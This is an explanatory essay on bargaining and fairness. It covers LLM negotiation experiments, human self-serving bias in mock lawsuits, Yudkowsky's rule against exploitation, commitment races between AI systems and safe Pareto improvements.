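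Researchers have recently repeated such experiments with language models. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had ten models bargain over the price of a single good, with copies of the same model as buyer and seller. Some pairs learned only whether a mutually beneficial price existed, while others learned exactly what the good cost the seller and was worth to the buyer. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the seller's average share of the gains in completed deals was as follows:

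| | Seller starts | Buyer starts |
|---|---|---|
| Two messages, existence of a deal known | 68.8% | 27.4% |
| Two messages, exact values known | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| Six messages, exact values known | 74.5% | 32.6% |

With two messages, one agent makes an offer and the other can only accept or refuse. An agent that knows the exact values can work out how little it needs to leave the other, and GPT-5.1 left almost nothing. In longer talks the starting agent still makes the last possible offer, so in theory it could take nearly everything. But several models divided the gains much more equally when they could exchange six messages. Grok 4.7 did not, and its sellers got 98.7% of the gains when they started and 17.4% when they didn't.

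The effect of information also varied. In Roth's experiments, people moved towards an equal split of the money when they knew both prizes. When the agents could exchange six messages, giving them exact values improved a combined measure of agreement and balance for seven of the ten models and worsened it for three.

Knowing more than the other side isn't always an advantage either. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports tests in which only one of two bargaining agents was fully informed, and the uninformed agent came out ahead. The informed agent opened with slightly less aggressive offers than when both were informed, and conceded more. Most of this effect came from the offers, since it persisted when GPT-5.2 agents could send no messages, though it was weaker for uninformed buyers. One small model, Qwen3-8B, didn't show the effect.

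*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that moving first made little difference. Agents negotiated a supply contract for up to ten rounds, and buyers received on average 54.1% of the gains when they proposed first and 52.8% when they didn't. The discount factors in the prompts mattered far more. They accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experimental conditions explained, although the conditions explained only about 15% of the total variation.

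The agents responded to patience in the direction theory predicts, but less strongly. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, theory predicted that the buyer would receive about 13% of the gains, but the buyer received 40%. When the factors were reversed, the prediction was 91% and the buyer received 71%. Something moved the agents towards an equal division, much as an expectation of equal money moved Roth's participants.

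Companies that bargain through agents can also choose how patient those agents are, because they can put any discount factor in the prompt, whatever their true factor is. When the true factor was 0.7, sellers using seven of the nine models did best on average by setting the prompt's factor to 0.9. Overstating patience didn't always help, and when the true factor was 0.9, buyers using five of the models did better with a lower one. But if both sides can choose how patient their agents are, they have one more thing to bargain over.

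### When an equal split wastes the gains

Expecting an equal split works well when two parties are dividing a dollar, but it can reduce their gains when they want different things. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, gave pairs of language models a shared supply of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each agent had its own projects, which needed particular combinations of resources, and wasn't shown the other's. The agents could talk before choosing what to buy. If together they tried to buy more of any resource than was available, neither earned anything that round.

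In 12.5% of 2,880 rounds, both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource. In nearly half of those rounds, they earned less in total than they could have. Yao and colleagues call this perfunctory fairness, because the agents divided the resources equally without finding out what each of them needed. When the researchers revealed both agents' projects at the start for one pair of models, wasteful equal splits fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%. But the agents didn't reach the best joint outcome any more often, because they now tended to repeat an early plan even when they could have improved on it.

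A habit that works among copies of one model may also fail against a different one. In Liang and Xu's study, when models bargained with their own copies, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's most capable model got 91% when it bought from a copy of itself, but only 61% when it bought from Google's. All 1,440 negotiations between different companies' top models ended in a deal, so the mismatch changed the shares but didn't prevent agreement.

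## Cooperating with someone who has a different idea of fairness

In Liang and Xu's study, top models from different companies always reached a deal when they bargained, even though their habits differed. People with different ideas of fairness often fail to reach a deal, which can happen even if both sides are honest.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis about two people who did the same task, one for 7 hours and the other for 10. The first received $25, and participants had to decide what the second should get. The second person would get $25 under equal total pay and $35.71 under equal hourly pay. Participants who believed they had done the 10 hours themselves chose $35.24 on average, close to equal hourly pay. Those who believed they had done the 7 hours chose $30.29 on average, about halfway between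 the two amounts.

### A lawsuit over a motorcycle accident

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) studied whether biases like this prevent agreement. Students were paired as a motorcyclist and a car driver after an accident, with the motorcyclist suing for $100,000. Both students read the same 27 pages of material from a real case in Texas, and knew that a judge had read it too and chosen an award. They had half an hour to settle. Each five-minute round that ended without a settlement cost each student $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never settled, the driver had to pay the judge's award. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money.

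The judge had awarded $30,560, though the students didn't know this. If a pair never settled, the driver paid that award and each side paid $25,000 in fees, so the motorcyclist ended up with $5,560 and the driver lost $55,560. Any first-round settlement between those two amounts would have left both better off.

Before bargaining, the students wrote down what they expected the judge to award and what settlement they considered fair. Some learned their roles before reading the case, and others only after writing these answers. Among students who knew their roles from the start, those playing the motorcyclist gave significantly higher figures than those playing the driver. These pairs also took longer to settle, and failed to settle more often, than pairs who learned their roles later. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, points out that the students had no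 strategic reason to exaggerate, because the other side never saw their answers. Accurate predictions also earned a bonus.

Earlier experiments had found only that people with more biased views settled less often, which could be because stubborn people tend both to hold biased views and to refuse settlements. Varying when students learned their roles rules out this explanation. According to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), the design is based on the hypothesis that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards.

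The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication successful.

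Evidence from other settings is consistent with the original result. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that costly strikes in their bargaining experiment lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of fairness were more biased. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, report a similar bias among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

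Telling people about the bias doesn't help much. In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues cite, people who had heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune. In the model in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining* (Kohnz 2006), this kind of naivety is what makes bargaining break down.

Making people argue against themselves works better. In their 1997 study, Babcock and colleagues had 49 pairs of business students negotiate the same lawsuit, and asked about half of the pairs to list the weaknesses of their own case first:

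| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Gap between predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The list probably changes what people expect more than what they consider fair. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) gave a similar instruction to half of 468 law students. The instruction reduced the bias in their predictions of the judge's decision, but their ideas of a fair settlement remained biased.

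### Learning agents with different standards

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues found a similar problem with learning agents, which lacked humans' self-serving biases. Some of the agents used a version of tit-for-tat in which they learned to maximise a measure of the players' joint welfare, cooperated on that basis, and punished opponents who didn't. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs, as if two companies had built them without consulting each other.

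In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the repeated Bach or Stravinsky game, agents with the same measure of welfare did slightly worse with strangers than with their training partners. Agents with different measures did much worse, because one went to Bach while the other went to Stravinsky. In a game where agents collected coins on a grid, some agents mistook a different idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

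Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable measures. If its opponent seemed to be following a different measure, the agent picked again at random from its own set, and it punished only real defection. Coordination failed only when the two agents' sets shared no measure. But an agent that accepts several measures always ends up using its opponent's measure when the opponent accepts only one. Agents that cooperate with more kinds of opponents are therefore easier to exploit.

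Better learning algorithms don't remove this difficulty. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule as two objectives that learning agents could maximise, and concludes that picking one is "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser". Agents that can talk may avoid breakdowns more often, as Liang and Xu's did, but talking doesn't determine which of them should give way.

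### Accepting less only if the other side loses too

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a way to be flexible without rewarding unfair demands. His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that can read each other's code and so make binding agreements. In each round, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over four rounds, mutual defection gives (8, 8), with your payoff first, and mutual cooperation gives (12, 12).

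Suppose the other agent's code shows that it will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if you cooperate in all four. The result, (9, 14), is on the Pareto frontier and is better for you than mutual defection. Yudkowsky argues that you should refuse anyway, because if you accept, every agent that can read your code will offer you only this.

Suppose the other agent honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair. (It would actually get at most 12.67 when you get 11, but this doesn't affect the argument.) If you both insist on your own idea of fairness, you end up at (8, 8). Yudkowsky suggests that you could both accept something like (10, 11). You get less than the 12 you consider fair, but you can accept this because the other agent also gets less than 12 and would have done better by agreeing with you. The other agent can accept for the same reason, since you get 10 instead of the 11 it considers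 fair for you.

The general rule is that an agent should accept less than its fair payoff only if the other agent also gets less than its fair payoff, with both judged by the first agent's standard of fairness. If bargaining fails, the agent should accept less than its Nash equilibrium payoff only if the other agent also does worse than in that equilibrium. Yudkowsky notes that this rules out giving in to blackmail.

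The rule removes the reward for a skewed claim. Suppose A considers the frontier point (*a*, *b*) fair. Any outcome that gives A at least *a* gives B at most *b*, because the point is on the frontier. A accepts less than *a* only if B gets less than *b*. So B can't get more than *b*, whatever it claims to believe, and it can get exactly *b* by agreeing with A.

Yudkowsky imagines each agent listing outcomes that are increasingly unfair to itself and increasingly bad for the other agent, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). The other agent makes a similar list from its own starting point, and the lists should meet somewhere unless the agents' ideas of fairness are very far apart. An agent can stop its list well before the Nash equilibrium if the outcomes become too skewed, and fall back on the equilibrium if the lists don't meet.

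The other agent's outside options matter too. Suppose a buyer wants 100 paperclips at a price you consider too low, and you agree to sell only 50 at that price. If the buyer can get the same offer from another seller, selling half as many doesn't satisfy the rule, because the buyer still ends up with 100 paperclips for less than the fair price.

### What each agent thinks the other deserves

Stuart Armstrong suggested a simpler version in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Each agent gets what the other considers fair for it. Suppose A considers the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule fair, which gives (6.86, 3.43), and B considers the egalitarian rule fair, which gives (4.5, 4.5). A then gets 4.5, its share under B's rule, and B gets 3.43, its share under A's rule. This is the most each agent can get without exceeding what the other considers fair.

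An agent's own idea of fairness affects only the other agent's payoff, so neither agent can gain by exaggerating, but neither has anything to lose by it either. B gets 3.43 whether it claims that A deserves 4.5 or that A deserves nothing.

One commenter illustrated this problem with agents called pirates, named after a well-known puzzle. A pirate maximises its own payoff and breaks ties by picking the option that is worst for the other agent. Pirates are as rational as any other agent in game theory, but under Armstrong's version they have no reason to leave A with anything. Agents that are slightly spiteful or make small mistakes could cause the same harm.

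The commenter therefore preferred Yudkowsky's rule, under which B loses something whenever it takes more from A. The penalty can be small. Suppose that for every unit A falls short of 6.86, A reduces what it will let B have by 0.1, starting from 3.43. B does the same for A, starting from 4.5. If *x* and *y* are the two payoffs, then

*y* = 3.43 − 0.1(6.86 − *x*) and *x* = 4.5 − 0.1(4.5 − *y*).

The solution is about (4.37, 3.18). Compared with Armstrong's version, the penalty lowers A's payoff by 0.13 and B's by 0.25, but B now loses 0.1 for every further unit it takes from A. This deters a pirate, and it also deters a spiteful agent unless that agent values each unit of harm to A at more than 0.1 units of its own payoff.

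A penalty of this kind looks somewhat like blackmail. The commenter conceded this but thought it was a reasonable exception, because the other agent loses nothing by complying. If agents can read each other's code reliably, they can make the penalty smaller and smaller, and the result approaches Armstrong's.

Another comment gives a reason not to make the penalty too small. Suppose B meets many agents like A. Most of them hold firmly to (6.86, 3.43), but a few would accept (4.5, 4.5). If B adopts the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, it gets 3.43 from every agent. If it insists on equal gains and there is no penalty, it gets 4.5 from the agents that give in and still gets 3.43 from the rest, so B does better by insisting even if only one agent gives in. With the penalty above, B gets only 3.18 from the firm agents, so it does better by insisting only if more than about 19% of the agents give in.

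The penalty has to be large enough that a few exploitable agents don't tempt everyone else into demanding more, because agents that have learned to insist on more will destroy a lot of value when they meet one another.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

An agent can also limit what others gain from unfair offers by accepting them only some of the time. In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer offers you part of $10. If you accept, the proposer keeps the rest, and if you refuse, neither of you gets anything.

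Suppose you think $5 each is fair, and the proposer offers you $4 and keeps $6. If you accept with probability 5/6, the proposer expects 5/6 × $6 = $5, the same as from offering you $5. If you accept slightly less often, the proposer expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better by offering $5. You still get $4 most of the time, whereas refusing every unfair offer would give you nothing.

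| Offer to you | Proposer keeps | Accept with probability just under | Your expected payoff, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 5/6 | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 5/7 | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 5/8 | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 5/9 | $0.56 |

*Abadarian Trades* (Udell, 2022) took this method from *planecrash*, a web novel Yudkowsky co-wrote. In a comment on Udell's post, Tom Shlomi gave a general formula. If you think the other side should gain *Y*, and it proposes a deal that gives it a larger gain, *Y′*, you accept with a probability slightly below *Y*/*Y′*. The gap below *Y*/*Y′* should grow as offers become more unfair, so that the proposer always does worse by asking for more.

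A commenter had come close to this in 2013. In Yudkowsky's example, the commenter suggested accepting (11, 13) with a probability of 80% and otherwise defecting throughout. The other agent then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, exactly what it would get from (12, 12), so it neither gains nor loses by skewing its claim, as in Armstrong's version. If (11, 13) were accepted slightly less often, the other agent would expect to lose by skewing its claim.

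The method also helps with the program that returns 9. Always giving in rewards the programmer, while always refusing can cost the agent a dollar for no benefit. If the agent gives in with a probability just under 5/9, the programmer gets slightly less than $5 on average, so submitting "return 9" doesn't pay. The agent doesn't need to know why somebody wrote the program. If it was there for some unrelated reason, the agent loses about 44 cents on average instead of a dollar.

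If A and B use this method and B makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer of (4.5, 4.5), A accepts it about 76% of the time, and both expect about 3.43. They can do better by planning a lottery together. If they choose A's fair outcome 31% of the time, B's 52% of the time, and no deal the remaining 16%, they expect (4.5, 3.43), as in Armstrong's version. If the chance of no deal were slightly higher, both would expect a little less, so neither could gain by exaggerating.

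Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, objected that you need to know how much the proposer would really gain. If a proposer who would gain 6 can persuade you that it would gain only 5, you will accept every time. Shlomi replied that any method that always reaches the frontier gives agents a reason to lie about their utilities, apart from some unattractive exceptions such as letting a randomly chosen agent decide everything. That is a fair defence of the method against other rules, but the method still works much better when the parties are dividing money or can read each other's preferences than when they have to rely on each other's word.

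### Fair sets and cooperative oracles

Yudkowsky stated his rule informally and for two agents. In 2017, *Cooperative Oracles* gave a version for any finite number of players. Each player chooses a strategy, which may be random, and has a fair set containing all the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. This set may include outcomes in which it exploits others. The players choose an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in everyone's fair set.

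For this to work, there must be some outcome that everyone considers fair. The post proves that one exists if the fair sets meet three requirements. Whatever the other players do, each player must have at least one response with which it would not consider itself exploited. Any mixture of two such responses must also be acceptable to that player, and the acceptable responses must not change abruptly when the others' strategies change slightly.

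The proof has three steps.

1. Combine the players' acceptable responses into a single map from outcomes to sets of outcomes. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, at least one outcome is an acceptable response to itself for every player at once, so it belongs to every fair set.
2. The set of all such outcomes is closed and bounded, so some of them give player 1 the highest payoff available in the set.
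3. Among those, choose the ones that are best for player 2, and so on. The outcomes that remain are Pareto optimal within the set.

In the post's examples, two players face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets twice the other's probability of cooperating minus its own, so full cooperation gives them 1 each. If each player objects only when the other gets more than it does, both fair sets contain the outcomes in which the players cooperate equally often, and the best of these is full cooperation.

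In another example, each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each lets the other have 0.8, minus 0.1 for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. Both therefore get a payoff *u* where *u* = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − *u*), which is about 0.767. They lose nearly a quarter of what full cooperation would give them, although each asked for only slightly more than an equal share. Most of the loss comes from the disagreement, since even Armstrong's version would give them only 0.8 each.

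The condition on fair sets also limits what a player can insist on. In this game, a player who always defects gets at least 0, so the other player's fair set can't require a defector to get less than 0. In general, a player can refuse to be exploited only if it can withhold the gains.

The post also includes a player who always cooperates and considers every outcome in which it does so fair. If the other player objects only to getting less, both players consider all of these outcomes fair, from (1, 1) to one in which the first player gets −1 and the other gets 2. All of them are Pareto optimal, and the procedure picks one arbitrarily. The procedure protects players only from what they themselves consider exploitation.

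### Where the fair point comes from

All these methods take a fair outcome as given. Yudkowsky acknowledged this by calling his fair outcome "magical", and said that a good way of implementing it might show what that outcome should be, though so far it hasn't. One commenter said Nash's product of gains was the only reasonable choice, but A and B would each do better under a different rule.

A commenter called Dagon asked why you should stop at a fair share if being known to refuse some offers makes others offer you more. You could refuse any offer below $8 out of $10. Shlomi replied that an opponent who reasons as you do would also insist on $8. Each of you would then get the $2 that the other considers fair for you, whereas two agents who both insisted on $5 would each get $5.

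This argument works well for similar agents in a symmetric game, where both can see that $5 is the obvious figure. It is weaker for A and B, because A's insistence on its favourite rule may only be evidence that B will insist on a different one. Dagon also doubted that most trading partners reason similarly enough for the argument to apply. If the other side has already committed, refusing its offer just loses you the deal.

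The mock lawsuit suggests that two people with self-serving ideas of fairness can both follow Yudkowsky's rule in good faith and still each see the other's claim as the skewed one. The rule gives them a reason to correct their bias, since with a penalty each does better by moving towards the other's view. But they have to recognise the bias first, and people tend to think that only their opponents have it.

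### More than two players

With three or more players, it is unclear whose opinion of a fair share should count. Suppose A, B and C share 12, and A and B disagree about what C deserves. If C gets the lower of the two amounts, either A or B can leave C with nothing by claiming that C deserves nothing, without losing anything itself. If each player instead gets the higher of the amounts the other two say it deserves, A and B can each claim that the other deserves nearly everything, and the shares will add up to more than 12.

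One commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed using a third agent, Charlie, to prevent waste. When Alice and Bob disagree, each gets what the other considers fair for them, and Charlie gets the rest. Alice and Bob still have no reason to exaggerate, but Charlie gains from their disagreements, so he might bribe one of them to claim more. The commenter suggested reducing everyone's payoff slightly to cancel out the gains from bribery, or adding more agents to make bribery harder. Even then, the scheme fails if every agent has to be part of the same deal, because nobody is left to take the surplus.

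The 2017 theorem covers any number of players, but it deals only with what each player can do alone. It doesn't rule out an outcome that two players would abandon to make a separate deal, which was the problem in Hanson's pie.

### When both agents are stubborn

Two players who divide $10 and insist on $8 each would get nothing in the Nash demand game. Under Armstrong's version, they get $2 each and waste $6. Whenever players divide a sum of money under this version, the waste equals the amount by which their claims exceed the total, so small disagreements waste little.

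Shlomi expected most reasonable rules to be similar enough that agents using different ones wouldn't end up far from the frontier. For A and B, Armstrong's version gives these results:

| A's rule | B's rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash | (6, 3.43) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | (4.5, 3.43) |
| Utilitarian | Nash | (6, 0) |
| Utilitarian | Egalitarian | (4.5, 0) |

The first result supports Shlomi, since B could gain only 0.57 more without reducing A's payoff. The last two don't, because B gets nothing from cooperating and so has no reason to do it. If A instead holds out for (9, 2) and B for (3, 5), they end up at (3, 2), where each gets half of what it would get at (6, 4).

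The lawsuit allows a rough comparison between Armstrong's version and ordinary haggling. A pair could save $50,000 in legal fees by settling at once. In the 1997 study, the two sides' predictions differed by $21,783 on average when they hadn't listed their weaknesses. If their ideas of a fair settlement differed by as much, Armstrong's version would have wasted at least that amount per pair. Haggling cost them $27,308 in fees, so the improvement would have been fairly small. Pairs who listed their weaknesses lost only $13,478. Reducing a disagreement about fairness seems better than finding a better way to bargain despite it, at least where people can be persuaded to consider the other side's case.

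At (4.5, 3.43), A and B would both gain by moving to (6, 4). Armstrong pointed out that they could keep negotiating, with each offering to move its idea of fairness towards the middle if the other does the same. But he noted that this makes blackmail possible again. An agent that expects a further round of concessions has a reason to start with a more extreme idea of fairness, the incentive Yudkowsky's rule was meant to remove.

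## Incompatible commitments and how to make failure cheaper

Instead of arguing about fairness, an agent can commit itself to a demand. If A makes itself unable to accept less than 9, and B finds out in time, B's best option is to take the remaining 2. But B can use the same tactic, and if both do, neither can back down.

### The advantage of going first

Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that bargainers can gain by giving up options in this way, because an opponent has no reason to hold out for a concession they can no longer make. For example, a union leader might stir up the members before wage talks so that they would reject anything less than the wage they expect.

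He imagined a buyer and a seller of a house who can each make an unbreakable promise about the price. If they bargain face to face, whoever promises first gets nearly all the gains. If they bargain by letter, a promise binds the person making it as soon as they sign it, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. By then both may have signed promises at incompatible prices, and the house goes unsold although both wanted the sale.

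*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026, Center on Long-Term Risk) describes the same problem for AI systems. Two systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so.

Suppose the resource is worth 10, the systems split it equally if neither locks in a demand, and a fight leaves each with −5:

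| | System 2 waits | System 2 locks in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **System 1 waits** | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **System 1 locks in 60%** | 6, 4 | −5, −5 |

A system that locks in gains 1 if the other waits and loses 9 if the other has locked in too. It should therefore lock in whenever it thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the other has done so.

Each system could instead promise to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But a system that is known to back down gives the other a reason to demand more. As DiGiovanni notes, each may therefore prefer a demand it can't withdraw.

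Daniel Kokotajlo called this kind of situation a commitment race in a 2019 post, *The Commitment Races Problem*. Agents that choose actions for their consequences want to commit early, so that others will adapt to them. They also have a reason to commit before thinking very hard about the other agent, because if they first work out what it will do, they may find that their best option is to give way. Commitments made without much thought are more likely to be bad.

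### Does it help to ignore commitments?

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. As in the ultimatum game, he would accept unfair demands only some of the time, so the other side would expect to lose by making them, no matter how early it had committed.

When refusal leads to a fight, an agent can refuse less often. In the table above, an agent that locks in 60% gets 6 if the other gives in and −5 if the other refuses. If the other gives in with a probability just under 10/11, the first agent's expected payoff is slightly less than 5.

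People seem to follow a rough version of this policy. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) point out in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* that responders in ultimatum game experiments often get an equal split, although standard theory predicts that they will accept even a tiny share. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that feelings about fairness and revenge commit people to resisting "commitment trickery", and that a reputation for resisting coercion is worth having.

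This argument is strong for opponents who calculate, because they foresee the refusal and don't make the demand. The best counterargument is that a race to commit first encourages opponents to commit before they can foresee a refusal. Refusing then comes too late to deter them, and the fight happens anyway.

A policy of refusing unfair demands is also a commitment. DiGiovanni counts even the resolution to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment, though some people argue that an agent following that theory doesn't need to commit itself. An agent that refuses unfair demands must also decide how large a fair share is. If A refuses anything below 6.86 and B refuses anything below 4, each believes it is only resisting exploitation, but no feasible outcome satisfies both. Agents who can no longer gain by racing to make demands may still gain by being the first to decide what counts as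 fair.

Refusal therefore probably removes most of the gain from deliberate exploitation, but agents who sincerely disagree or who committed too soon still collide. This is a reason to look for ways to make collisions less harmful.

### The Demand Game

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. In the main example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that turns out to contain oil. Each parliament appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to raise an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer give these payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

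| | Demand, army | Yield, army | Demand, no army | Yield, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Yield, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country does better with an army whatever the other does, so both representatives raise one. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war, which is worth −3 to each. The parliaments trust their representatives' judgement more than their own, and have no idea how likely a war is.

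They can still improve on leaving the decision to the representatives. Both parliaments forbid their representatives to raise an army, and tell them to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. They could do this by paying the representatives according to that figure. The representatives now face a game with the same numbers as the armed one:

| | Demand, no army | Yield, no army |
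|---|---|---|
| **Demand, no army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield, no army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the representatives would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed demands, and if one would have yielded, that one still yields. The only difference for the countries is that an unarmed clash is actually worth 1 to each of them. Neither parliament had to predict how its representative would bargain.

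For instance, if the representatives play the symmetric equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so there is a war one time in sixteen. Each country's expected payoff is 0.75. With the new instructions, it rises to 1.

The argument depends on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an action if another action would be better whatever the opponent does, and removing such inferior actions doesn't change how they play. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way, even if the actions have different names.

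The assumption about structure is easier to doubt. Schelling's focal points show that names and context can affect what people choose, and a diplomat may find it easier to insist on a demand when no soldiers are involved. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the description of the game should include any context that matters. That makes the assumption more plausible, but it also means fewer real disputes will have the same structure.

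The instructions must also depend on each other, or one country could raise an army while the other had none. As in other program games, each parliament can tell its representative to play the modified game if the other country's instructions are identical, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a safe Pareto improvement can always be an equilibrium of this kind if the original way of playing gives each party at least its minimax payoff.

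### Why the bargaining has to stay the same

Making failure less harmful can backfire if the parties respond by taking more risks. If a failed negotiation left each of the two AI systems in the earlier example with 0 instead of −5, locking in 60% would be worthwhile when the chance that the other had done so was below 20%, rather than below 10%.

| | Chance that each locks in | Each system's expected payoff |
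|---|---|---|
| Failure costs 5 | 10% | 4.9 |
| Failure costs nothing, and they adjust | 20% | 4.8 |
| Failure costs nothing, but they bargain as before | 10% | 4.95 |

The first two rows show the equilibrium in which both systems randomise. The systems lose more from the extra collisions than they save, so they gain only if they keep bargaining as though failure would still lose them 5.

One way to do this is simulated conflict. The parties keep their original strategies, but if talks fail, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of a lottery for a disputed territory, in which each side has the same chance of winning as it would in the war. If the territory is worth 10, one side has a 70% chance of winning, and war lowers each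 side's payoff by 8, then the two sides' expected payoffs are −1 and −5 from war, and 7 and 3 from the lottery. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

Surrogate goals limit the harm to an agent when a threat against it is carried out. Suppose an agent builds a successor that cares about keeping an unimportant lamp switched off, and will concede as much to protect the lamp as to protect what the agent originally valued. If switching on the lamp is slightly easier for a threatener than causing real damage, the threatener will threaten the lamp instead. It gets the same concessions, and if it carries out the threat, nothing the agent originally valued is harmed.

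According to DiGiovanni, the agent only has to be equally likely to give in to either threat. It doesn't need to change its preferences in general. A threatener may doubt that the agent would give in over a lamp, but the agent can compensate by also giving in to lamp threats that are somewhat easier to carry out.

The order of decisions seems important. A successor that really cares about the lamp will be careful about provoking threats to it. But if the original agent first arranges for only the lamp to be at risk and then decides how firmly to bargain, it has little to lose by being stubborn. The threatener would then do worse than before, and might prefer to keep threatening something important.

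DiGiovanni discusses two ways to state the requirement that bargaining shouldn't become more aggressive. Participation independence requires an agent to demand what it would have demanded if the other party had refused to take part in the improvement. Foreknowledge independence requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known of that refusal in advance. Suppose an agent expects the other party to take part and therefore commits to demanding 60%, even if the other party refuses. If it had expected a refusal, it would have chosen 50%. This agent satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence. Researchers disagree about whether participation independence is enough.

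### What each player can secure

Each party might refuse to adopt an improvement for fear of being exploited, even if everyone would benefit once all had adopted it. DiGiovanni and colleagues study when players who submit programs would choose to adopt such an improvement. In their example, two players each submit a program that picks one of three time slots. They meet only if both programs pick the same slot, and otherwise both get 0. Meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 is worth only 1 to each player.

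Each player thinks the other has probably submitted a program that demands its player's favourite slot but accepts another if the opposing program's demand is fixed. Each therefore submits a program with a fixed demand for their own favourite slot, and the players don't meet. Both respond sensibly to their beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong.

Each player can add a renegotiation step to their program. If both do, and their original choices would waste some of the gains, the programs compare proposals for a better outcome. If the proposals match, the programs carry them out. Otherwise, the original choices stand. The players still have to make the same proposal, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program offer a set of outcomes instead of just one. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players.

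A player can safely offer the other player no more than that player would get by conceding completely. If player 1 offers more, player 2 has a reason to let the original negotiation fail. Player 2's worst efficient outcome is meeting in slot 1, which gives it 1, so player 1 can offer outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. If player 2 does the same, both players' offers include (1, 1), and they can meet in slot 3.

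In general, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to do worse by extending its offers in this way, and that if all players do so, each gets at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. This resembles Yudkowsky's rule in that the fallback doesn't reward anyone for refusing to concede.

The proof needs strong assumptions about what the players believe. Each must be certain that the others won't treat its program worse merely because it is willing to renegotiate. Each must also be certain that if it adds these outcomes to its offers, the others won't withdraw outcomes it would have liked better. Indifferent players must also choose to offer more, and the programs must be able to read each other exactly.

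These beliefs are reasonable if opponents look closely at what a program offers, since they gain nothing by punishing the additional offers. But an opponent might check only whether a program uses safe Pareto improvements, and bargain harder against those that do. DiGiovanni raises this objection and also reports a flaw in the 2024 algorithm, which makes the fallback available to any opponent that uses the right type of program. Such an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but that still needs checking.

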